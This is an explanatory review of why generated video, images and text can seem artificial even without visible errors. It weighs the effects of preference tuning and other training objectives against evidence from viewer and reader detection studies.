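# Why Generated Media Without Visible Errors Still Reads as Artificial, and What That Says About Training Objectives

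## The puzzle and how generators are trained

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or video in response to a written request, or prompt. A few years ago, most people could recognise the output by its artifacts, meaning errors that a person can point to, such as a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in no known alphabet. The leading models now make far fewer of these errors, but people still recognise some of the output as machine-made, or find it eerie or dull, even when they cannot name anything wrong with it.

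Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed this reaction in a laboratory study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* They showed 40 people five-second clips of scenes such as a lit match being lowered into a glass of water. Half the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 had generated the others, each from a still frame and a description of a real clip. The viewers had to say which clips were real, and the researchers later asked them how they had decided. Twenty-five described looking for violations of physics and similar faults. The other 15 described a general feeling, in remarks such as "Everything looks too perfect".

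Perfection is an odd thing to complain about, since it isn't usually a defect, and the complaint gives an engineer nothing to fix. The viewer may also have misdescribed what they saw. Some of the generated clips contained errors, such as a tennis ball that turned from green to brown, and a person might react to such an error without identifying it.

### Four separate claims

Someone who says a clip looks off may mean that a machine made it, that it unsettles them, that it is not very good, or that they have seen many like it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

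Viewers can be right or wrong about how a work was made, so researchers test detection by comparing their answers with the work's provenance (the true history of who or what made it, and how). Eeriness is a feeling, and a viewer can have it about a real film or lack it about a fake. The usual word for it is "uncanny", an allusion to the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the discomfort that almost-human figures cause. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured detection and eeriness separately by asking viewers to classify the source of each video and, in a separate question, rate its eeriness on a seven-point scale.

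People can also recognise a work as machine-made without thinking less of it. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran an online test of 50 pictures, leaving out AI-made ones with obvious defects. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took part. Only 9% of them thought a human had made "Ancient Gate", an AI-made picture, which was the lowest share for any picture in the test. Yet 327 people named it as their favourite, compared with an average of about 183 per picture, and only 22% of those 327 thought a human had made it.

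The complaint about sameness differs from the others because it concerns a set of works. In *The 100,000 whys of AI*, the technology blogger lcamtuf (2026) collected about 150 book covers that Amazon returned for the search "100000 whys". Any one of them could pass for the cover of an ordinary children's reference book, but side by side they share a cartoon rocket, a golden retriever and, along the whole top row, a roaring dinosaur in the same corner. The shared title is weak evidence, since the search selected for it and it probably comes from a 1929 book. The dinosaur is harder to explain by chance, although lcamtuf infers that the covers were machine-made largely from their resemblance.

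Researchers call growing similarity between works homogenisation, and a common way to measure it is to average a similarity score over all pairs in a set of *n* outputs:

$$S=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

The formula compares pairs of outputs, so it is undefined for a single output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, states that casual users miss the loss of diversity because it "can only be seen corpus-wide". Sameness across outputs therefore cannot by itself explain why someone who encounters a single clip finds it strange. The explanation also needs a link between the set and the single clip, and the obvious candidate is the viewer's memory of earlier outputs.

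### Learning to imitate: the base model

lcamtuf sets out and then rejects a respectable argument for doubting that generated text is recognisable. The argument is that a language model is a statistical model of how people write, so its output should pass any statistical test for human writing. This is nearly true of one stage of training, but not of the products most people use, because their developers train the models beyond that stage.

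Developers begin with a very large collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of it and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to make the token that really came next more probable:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss *L*. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If one writer in a thousand would choose a peculiar word, the model does best by giving that word a probability of one in a thousand. A perfect model, sampled at exactly these probabilities, would produce text as varied as its training data. Actual models fall short of that,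 and developers often sample in a way that favours likelier tokens, which makes rare choices less common even before any later training.

Most image and video generators learn by removing noise. The developers take a picture *x*₀, mix in random noise ε until little or nothing of the picture remains, and train a network to estimate, from the noisy version *x*ₜ and a caption *c*, what noise they added:

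$$L(\theta)=\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here *t* is how far the corruption has gone. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate a little at a time until an image emerges. Video generators do the same with a stack of frames. Most image generators also use guidance, which amplifies the caption's effect on each estimate. Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better and look less varied, without using any human preferences.

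A model with only this training, whether it predicts tokens or reconstructs pictures, is a base model.

### Learning to please: post-training

Base models are awkward to use. A base language model may continue a question with five more questions, because many web pages list questions together. Post-training is everything developers then do to the base model.

It usually starts with fine-tuning on chosen examples. Developers gather prompts *x* with answers *y* that they consider good, or captions with pictures that they consider attractive, and go on training with those alone. For text the loss is the old one on new data, with π for the model:

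$$L(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Whoever picks the examples also picks a manner, and the model learns both.

Good examples are slow to write, while comparisons are quick. So developers next show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn the choices into numbers they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which every output has a hidden score *r* and the gap between two scores sets the odds:

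$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means it wins 95% of the time.

Nobody can ask people about every output a model might produce, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to supply the score. They adjust its internal numbers φ until it gives the chosen output *y_w* a higher score than the rejected *y_l*, as often and as clearly as the human choices warrant:

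$$L(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This step discards a good deal of information. If half the raters like plain prose and half like ornate prose, the network still has to give each text a single score. It also scores each output without reference to the generator's other answers, so a charming story gets the same score the millionth time it appears as the first.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers add a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), a charge for moving away from the distribution π_ref that the generator started with:

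$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's outputs. The second measures how much more probable, on average, those outputs have become since the start of training, and β sets how heavily this increase is penalized. When β is zero, the generator does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. A large β keeps the generator close to its starting point, including in how varied its outputs are.

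Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, is a shortcut. It skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and works on the human choices themselves:

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much the generator has raised or lowered an output's probability since this training began. Training widens the gap between the fractions for the chosen and rejected outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, it is designed to reach the same result as the longer method.

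Both routes are forms of preference tuning, which trains a model toward outputs that people, or a model of people, chose over alternatives. *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes the sameness of generated prose and pictures to post-training, above all preference tuning. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others are as good. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) was an early paper to apply the term, using it for 4,374 stories from successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. But a finished product has been through every stage above, so the sameness of its outputs alone cannot show which stage caused it.

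### Telling apart, and leaning one way

Claims about detection usually come with an accuracy figure, and accuracy mixes two things. Sensitivity is how well a person tells generated works from real ones. Response bias is how far the person leans toward one answer regardless. Suppose that four people each watch 100 generated clips and 100 real ones (the numbers are invented):

| Viewer | Generated clips called AI (hits) | Real clips called AI (false alarms) | Accuracy | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *c* |
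|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Carla | 95 | 55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| David | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

The last two columns come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of zero means the viewer cannot tell the classes apart, and a negative *c* means the viewer leans toward answering "AI".

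Anna and Ben are equally good at telling real clips from AI ones, but one tends to answer "AI" and the other "real." Carla is better at telling them apart than either of them, but her accuracy is no higher because she calls more than half of the real clips AI. David catches nine fakes in ten, but he calls real clips AI just as often, so he can't tell the two apart.

Something close to Carla's pattern occurs in practice. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI images but correctly identified only 31.8% of the real photographs. Human crowds can lean the same way. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) examined a Reddit forum whose members missed 24 of 119 AI-made posts and called 55 of 166 real ones AI. These rates give a *d′* of about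 1.3 and a *c* of −0.2, so the members had real skill at telling the posts apart but leaned toward calling them AI.

The tilt also matters outside the laboratory. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won that year's Caine Prize, was then accused of using AI to write, and has since been cleared. Any theory of why machine prose is recognizable has to account for cases like his as well as for correct identifications.

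### The rival explanations

Several causes could produce a viewer who says that everything looks too perfect. They can operate together, but they have different consequences for training.

The simplest explanation is that people react to errors without being able to say what they were. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people watched each clip twice. In one clip, a dispenser pours grapefruit juice, but the level of the liquid never changes. People's eyes followed the stream on the first viewing and moved toward the level on the second. If errors like this explain the whole reaction, it should fade as generators improve, and the training objective is not the cause.

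Excess typicality would be harder to fix. The output would contain no mistakes but also nothing unusual, so every generated kitchen would look like an average kitchen. Preference tuning could cause this through typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. The reward model would learn this tendency, and the generator would learn to exploit it. If so, preference tuning should make a base model's output blander, and even viewers who have never seen generated media should be able to sense the blandness.

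lcamtuf's own explanation is a learned house style. No single mannerism of the models is foreign to human writing, but they fall back on the same bundle of mannerisms for almost any prompt, and readers come to know the bundle. This is easy to confuse with typicality. A house style can be quite untypical, as when a model leans on a word that most people hardly use. The two also differ over newcomers, who should notice nothing until they have seen enough examples, and a new generator with different habits should escape recognition for a while.

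Believing that a work came from an AI can make it seem artificial even if the work itself is no different. A reader in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) thought a text was well written, but learning of the AI's part in it "made it feel like it lacked a soul". Experimenters can isolate this effect by changing only the label, but this is harder when there is no label and viewers guess the source. Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, but the data cannot show whether the liking led to the guess or the guess to the liking. To the extent that belief about the source makes media seem artificial, changing the training objective would not help.

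There may also be no real effect. People remember the fakes they caught and seldom hear about the ones they missed, so their confidence that they can spot fakes is weak evidence that they can. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) tested untrained viewers, who recognised only 43% of clips generated from text alone and judged 64% of real footage correctly. If the only possible answers were "real" and "AI", they called 36% of the real footage AI, so *d′* was about 0.2, barely above guessing. The same viewers recognised 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image. That rate is far too high to be guesswork, though artifacts that anyone could have named may account for some of it.

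## Experiments with viewers of generated video and images

In 1970, long before image generators, Mori guessed that people would like robots more as the robots became more humanlike, but would suddenly feel revulsion when the likeness was almost complete. He named this drop the uncanny valley.

### The uncanny valley

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of Mori's essay, plots affinity against human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up a hill. The curve then plunges into a valley. Near the bottom is a prosthetic hand with veins and fingerprints, which looks real until somebody shakes it and finds it cold and limp. Mori expected movement to deepen the valley. He cited a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and whose smile turned creepy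 at half speed. Mori offered these anecdotes to guide designers and had no measurements.

In Mori's essay on the uncanny valley, a prosthetic hand becomes eerie when a person realises that it is artificial. His example doesn't cover pictures whose origin the viewer never discovers, and later explanations of the valley differ on how people feel about such pictures.

According to the mismatch account, people feel uneasy when the parts of a figure differ in realism. Lifelike skin leads them to expect lifelike eyes, so glassy eyes startle them. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* adds the example of a human voice coming from a robot's head. An image whose parts are all equally convincing should cause no unease. But a mismatch need not be an error. A portrait with natural hair and slightly too even skin is mismatched, even though some people have skin that even.

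According to the uncertainty account described in *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, a figure on the border between human and non-human is unpleasant because viewers are torn between the two categories. For video, the border would be between recorded and generated footage. A flawless clip that nobody suspects would then cause no unease, but viewers who know that half the clips are fake might feel uneasy about any clip they doubt, including a real one.

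The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that machines are unnerving when they seem able to feel. This could apply to a flawless generated face once the viewer learns that it isn't a real person, but hardly to a video of juice running into a glass. So none of these accounts explains why an error-free landscape would seem eerie if nobody has called it fake.

Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found good support for the mismatch explanation and too few studies to judge the uncertainty explanation. They found no consistent support for Mori's idea that movement strengthens the effect, or for the simplest version of the valley, in which any almost-human figure is eerie. They also list atypical features as a possible cause. If that were the cause, generated images that look too typical should be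 less eerie than photographs.

*A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports unease after a twentieth of a second, which is too short to inspect a picture part by part. The unease also seems to depend on fine detail. In *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026) found that blurring images that blend a robot with a human made the drop in familiarity ratings for the intermediate blends smaller. If people react to fine detail that quickly, their failure to name a fault is poor evidence that there was none.

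### Where people look

Eye tracking can detect reactions that viewers don't put into words. In the October 2026 study that included the grapefruit juice, Shi and colleagues used a camera that records where the eyes pause and how far they jump between pauses. They paired films of simple physical events, such as toppling dominoes, with versions that Veo 3.1 had made from the same first frame. Forty people each judged whether 20 clips, half of them generated, were real or generated after two viewings. No one saw both versions of a scene. They were right 78.4% of the time, which implies a *d′* of about 1.6 if they had no bias toward either answer, and more if they did.

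People's eyes covered less of the frame in generated clips than in real ones. The total path of their gaze was 14% shorter in the first viewing and 19% shorter in the second, and each pause lasted about 20 milliseconds longer in the first viewing. When a clip played again, people returned to the same places more with generated clips than with real ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that a generated clip has less to come back to.

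That would fit excess typicality well, because viewers need to look only once at a scene with nothing unusual in it. But errors could have the same effect, since someone who sees a ball change colour will probably look at the ball again. Errors could also have the opposite effect and draw the eyes to a new place, as in the juice clip. Without a count of the errors in each clip, we can't tell how much of the difference in gaze they explain. The amount of movement may matter too. Each pair of clips starts from the same frame, but if less happens afterwards in the generated one, people have less reason to look around.

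The viewers also knew from the start that some of the clips were fake, so they were already looking for signs of it on the first viewing. Ordinary watching may be different. In the group's earlier study, Shi and colleagues showed 40 people 20 clips and asked them only to describe each in a sentence, then asked them to judge whether 20 others were real. Eye movements did not differ reliably between real and generated clips in either part. People's pupils were wider for generated clips when they were judging, but the researchers had not controlled the clips' brightness. Eye movements did vary with the viewers' own verdicts, and their eyes paused more often on generated clips they ended up calling real.

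The two studies disagree about whether a clip's true origin affects how people watch it. Their designs may explain this. The October study compared two versions of the same scene, which removes the large differences between scenes, while half the clips in the earlier study came from a stock library. Viewers in the earlier study were also right less often, at 66.4%, which makes the effects of verdict and origin easier to separate than in the October data. Of the 18 gaze differences that appeared when the October clips were sorted by verdict, 15 also appeared when they were sorted by origin.

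The earlier study does show that people easily miss an error when they aren't looking for one. In one generated clip, a stick pokes a balloon until it bursts, and the stick becomes two along the way. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI paid more attention to the stick.

Shi and colleagues found that viewers who said they looked for violations of physics paused more often and made shorter jumps than those who went by feeling. They don't report which group was right more often, so the study doesn't show whether a general feeling that something is off is reliable. Viewers did better on physics scenes (70.8%) than on stock footage (62.0%). This could be because broken physics gave many clips away, but professional stock footage may also look artificial when it is real.

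For the second part of the October study, 50 new viewers watched clips from five other generators: Adobe's Firefly, OpenAI's Sora 2, Pika 2.2, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 3.0. Each generator had made all 60 scenes, giving 300 clips. Viewers who judged a clip to be AI-generated then rated its realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded a 5 for viewers who thought it was real. They then trained a classifier to predict from gaze alone whether a clip's average rating was above 3.

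The classifier used 24 numbers for each clip. Eight measured how closely a viewer's first look matched the second, and the other 16 compared each look with a program's prediction of where people's eyes would go. The classifier was right for 71.3% of the clips it had not trained on. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55%, and a classifier using standard automatic measures of video quality scored 60%. Using only the eight numbers that compared the two looks gave 68.7%. With data from only one viewer per clip, the full classifier was right for only 56%.

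Gaze does carry a signal, but only when averaged over several people. That signal is also tied to the viewers' verdicts, because the cameras recorded people while they were deciding, and someone who already suspects a clip may stare at the suspicious part. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that viewers' eyes respond to something before they notice it.

The forecasting program adds another uncertainty because its training data was natural video. *Limits of Visual Saliency Models for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) recorded the gaze of 13 people watching 72 generated clips with various artifacts. The viewers' gaze agreed closely, but four such programs mostly predicted it badly. A poor match between viewers' gaze and the forecast may therefore come from the program's errors. The most useful comparison, between first and second looks, doesn't depend on the program.

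### Telling generated clips from real ones

Other researchers have used a wider range of scenes, and their viewers did worse. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, historical scenes and films. Half were real, and the viewers could replay each one as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time. The table gives the share of each kind that they called AI, and the *d′* that results from comparing it with the real footage:

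| Kind of clip | Number | Called AI | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 18 | 36% | – |
| Animated from a still image | 6 | 79% | 1.16 |
| Real footage extended beyond its frame | 6 | 49% | 0.33 |
| Generated from text alone | 6 | 43% | 0.18 |
| All generated clips | 18 | 57% | 0.53 |

These results can't establish whether animating a still makes a clip look more artificial, because the designers used a different model for each method. Google's Veo 3 made the clips from text, and LTX Video, from the software company Lightricks, animated the stills. Viewers may have found one model's output less convincing. Each combination of method and theme also had only two clips, so one bad clip could change a figure a great deal.

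Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers had "a general bias toward assuming synthetic origins". They base this on how often viewers misjudged the real footage. But people who are bad at the task will misjudge real clips even if they lean toward neither answer, so a test for bias has to include the generated clips as well. Viewers called 57% of those AI, along with 36% of the real ones, which means that "AI" made up only 46.5% of all their answers. The formula for bias gives

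$$c=-\tfrac12\big(z(0.57)+z(0.36)\big)=-\tfrac12(0.18-0.36)=+0.09$$

which is a very slight lean toward "real".

The claim may still hold for nature scenes, where viewers judged about 52% of the real clips to be AI-generated. Good landscape footage has clean light and no clutter, and perhaps it looks too perfect to people who have been told to expect fakes. If so, perfection is an unreliable clue, because professional footage of real places can look that way too.

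*Sure Enough to Share?*, a larger study, found almost no bias toward answering "real" or "generated" (*c* = 0.02). 973 American adults each judged 18 clips of everyday subjects such as cooking and sports. Half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and the other half were real footage matched by topic. Viewers judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, with an average *d′* of 0.66.

They also estimated their scores beforehand. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Much of this gap is luck, so it is weak evidence that the worst judges are the most overconfident. On a test of 18 clips, the scores of people with exactly the same ability would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 14, so chance accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in scores.

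### Measuring eeriness

*Sure Enough to Share?* pretested candidate clips by having 100 people who were not in the main experiment rate them for eeriness on a seven-point scale. Among the clips selected for the experiment, the generated ones averaged 3.26 and the real ones 3.07. The difference was not statistically significant, and both averages were below the midpoint of the scale.

The scale should have favoured finding a difference between generated and real clips. Viewers rated whether each clip looked artificial or natural and synthetic or real, as well as how "creepy" and "weird" it was, so anyone who recognised a generated clip would have raised its score. The subject of a clip seems to have mattered more than its source. Environmental clips, whose topics included wildfires, averaged 3.39, compared with 2.94 for entertainment. Viewers even rated real environmental footage (3.36) eerier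 than generated entertainment (3.02). However, the pilot was small, and its margin of error allows for a difference of up to about one point between generated and real clips.

These ratings fit poorly with the uncertainty account, which predicts the most unease near the border between real and fake. Viewers classified the clips correctly only about 60% of the time, so many of the clips must have been close to that border. A fair test would also need clips that were easy to classify, to see whether viewers found them less eerie.

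*Uncanny or Not?* (2025), a study of how autistic and non-autistic people respond to generated faces, also found little discomfort. When asked open-ended questions, only 3.5% of participants reported specific discomfort with AI-generated content. Few people in these two studies seem to have felt anything as strong as "uncanny," a word often used to describe generated media.

### Faces

Some studies of generated faces found the reverse of an uncanny valley. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people could not tell generated faces from photographs and found the generated ones more trustworthy. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reported that 124 adults judged generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. The participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

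Miller and colleagues argue that viewers can mistake generated faces for real ones because the faces are close to average. Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face space", where each dimension is one way faces differ and the average face is at the centre. Distinctive faces lie further out and are easier to remember. If generated faces lie closer to the centre, viewers may find them familiar and take that as a sign that they are real.

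*Too good to be true* (Dunn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that averageness can also reveal that a face is generated. It tested 36 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and 89 others. Neural networks trained to identify people placed the generated faces nearer the centre of face space than the real ones. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely the super-recognisers were to call it AI, and they outperformed the others by 7%. This makes sense geometrically, because hardly any real face lies close to the average in a space with many dimensions. Amy Dawel, who worked on this study and the one by Miller and colleagues, said that the best generated faces are recognisable by what's "too right" rather than by what's wrong with them, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*.

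This experiment comes closest of those here to showing that people can recognise generated media by its typicality. But the other 89 participants' judgments had no connection with how average a face was, and according to beSpacific's *Can you detect an AI generated face?*, people of ordinary ability did only slightly better than chance. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) notes that, although the super-recognisers had an advantage, some ordinary participants beat some of them. A clue that only a few experts use can't explain why so many people say that generated pictures look off.

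Nor does an average-looking face have to come from preference tuning. Nightingale and Farid's faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator that learned by competing with a second network, which tried to tell its pictures from photographs. Nobody rated its pictures as part of the training. People who use such generators often apply a setting called truncation, which moves the code *w* for each new face toward the average code *w̄*:

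$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

Setting ψ to 0.5 moves every face halfway to the average. The faces then have fewer defects and look more alike, and the training objective causes neither change.

Newer generators may not make average faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used 20 photographs of real faces and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, which generates images by removing noise. They showed each face for 2.75 seconds to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Participants were right 65.5% of the time (*d′* = 0.85), with a bias toward answering "real". They called about 74% of the real faces real but only 43% of the generated ones, so the generated faces did not look more real than the photographs. Participants also rated the generated faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd.

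The experiment differed from the older one in several ways. It used racially diverse faces, while Miller and colleagues used only White ones, and it showed participants labelled examples before they began. But Ivory and colleagues also cite a direct test of averageness by Ivory and Nightingale, in which a face's closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real it looked to people, whichever kind of generator had made it.

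*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* found that people remembered generated faces better than real ones. This is another reason to doubt that generated faces are more average, since average faces should be harder to remember. Participants also found the generated faces more attractive, which may be why they remembered them better, and they could tell generated faces from real ones at better than chance.

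Participants in the Firefly experiment also said which of eight features they had relied on. Most relied heavily on image quality, and many on symmetry or on whether the eyes looked alive, but relying on these features was not associated with accuracy. Only reliance on smooth skin was associated with correct answers. Smooth skin falls between an artifact and a style. People can point to it, but it isn't a mistake in any particular picture, because some real people have it. It is a useful clue only because it is more common in generated faces than in photographs, which viewers have to know from experience or examples.

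The same 172 people listened to recordings of human speakers and to cloned voices, and were right only 54% of the time. Skill with faces explained about 2% of the variation in skill with voices. This gives no support to the idea that people have a general sense for what is real, which should make those who are good with faces good with voices too. However, the voice test was so hard that it could hardly have revealed a strong connection.

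Knowing a face well may not help viewers tell a generated image of it from a photograph. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports this for celebrity images made with ChatGPT's image generator, even though a viewer who has seen an actor in a dozen films has a much better standard of comparison than someone looking at a stranger.

### Whether anything was wrong with the clips

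To show that something besides errors gives generated media away, researchers would have to test people on media without errors. Most of these experiments had other aims. Shi and colleagues took their scenes from a collection built to test whether video models understand physics, so errors like the one in the juice clip were likely. The designers who worked with Sarfraz and colleagues made several versions of each clip and kept the best one, which would have removed the worst errors but not necessarily the subtle ones.

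*Sure Enough to Share?* excluded clips with an artificial overall appearance, such as unnatural textures, and deliberately kept some with small physical errors so that the difficulty would vary. This was sensible in a study of overconfidence, but the question here needs almost the opposite selection, with clips that look artificial even though viewers can't find a definite fault. Both the study's *d′* of 0.66 and its lack of a clear difference in eeriness come from the clips it kept.

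*Too good to be true* removed faces with obvious flaws, but it is hard to know whether that was enough, because people overlook many errors. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 other people on faces from the same family of generators as StyleGAN2. Without training, the super-recognisers did no better than chance and the others did worse, according to Scimex's *'Super-recognisers' could be trained to better spot AI-generated faces*. Training that pointed out typical rendering errors helped both groups. Unless the training only made people more suspicious, the faces must have contained errors that they had been missing.

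In a 2025 study by Negar Kamali and colleagues, some 50,000 people made about 750,000 judgments. Their accuracy depended on how long an image stayed on the screen, how complex the scene was, and what kinds of artifact it contained. People who see no flaws in a picture after a few seconds may notice some if they look longer.

A better test would begin with inspectors examining every clip frame by frame, with no time limit. They shouldn't know which clips are real, because people also find faults in real footage. In the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, viewers labeled about a third of the real clips as AI and had to say what looked unrealistic in each. A generated clip would pass if the inspectors reported no more faults in it than in its real counterpart. New viewers would then judge whether the clips that passed were real or generated and rate how eerie they were. If they still told generated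 clips from real ones at better than chance, errors would be an unlikely explanation. None of these experiments included such a check, so we don't know how many errors their generated media contained.

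## Experiments with readers of generated text

Written text avoids part of this problem because it has no visual errors, such as the wrong number of hands or an implausible liquid level. If the grammar is sound and the facts are right, a reader who recognises a paragraph as machine-made must be reacting to the way it is written. Text can still contain a wrong date or an invented quotation, but an editor can check for those line by line.

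### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. Language models wrote the other half, each based on the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length of one of the real articles. The readers rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced their decision and explained each verdict in a paragraph, without being told whether they were right.

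The researchers first asked five people to identify which of 60 articles were machine-written. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written half of them. Four of the five never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, judged almost all the articles correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did about as well as the fifth on the same articles.

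On that batch, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, which gives a *d′* of about 3.3. The other four caught 56.7% but also flagged about 52% of the human articles, for a *d′* of about 0.1. Their average confidence was nearly as high, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

Only the frequent users read the remaining 240 articles. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each reader correctly identified and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged as AI. For the paraphrased batch, the researchers reworded GPT-4o's articles to disguise them. For the last batch, they told OpenAI's o1-pro how to avoid sounding like an AI.

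| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

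The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300, while a single reader was wrong about 9% of the time. On average, each reader caught 87% of the AI articles and mistook 6% of the human ones for AI. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong about roughly two articles in 300. Voting works this well only when people make different mistakes, and these readers did look for different things. For example, one noticed the names of the people in the articles, while another looked for unnatural quotations.

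### What gave the articles away

The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. They had come to expect generated text to use words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and hopeful, vague endings. One reader commented "Hello, AI" on reaching a closing paragraph that contained a "testament" and a "beacon of hope and inspiration".

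Few of these clues are errors. Several readers even counted flawless grammar as evidence of a machine, since human writers make small mistakes. Names are the clearest example of a clue that isn't an error. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. A name like Emily gives readers reason to suspect an article only if they remember it from dozens of other generated articles.

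The articles did have some faults. The models had no interviews or notes, so they often made up people and quotations, and one reader complained that "every expert speaks the same way". Readers mentioned quotations in 22% of their explanations. A journalist who gave the model real notes would remove that clue. Since Russell and colleagues didn't check the facts in the articles, we can't tell how much of the readers' success came from style and how much from the lack of reporting.

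To disguise the last batch, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone following it. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of them. When GPT-4o used the same guidebook to detect the articles, it caught 3%. This suggests that the readers knew more than they had managed to write down, although GPT-4o may simply be a poor judge. The readers noticed, for example, that titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." kept appearing before people's names in the disguised articles.

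### Learning to see it

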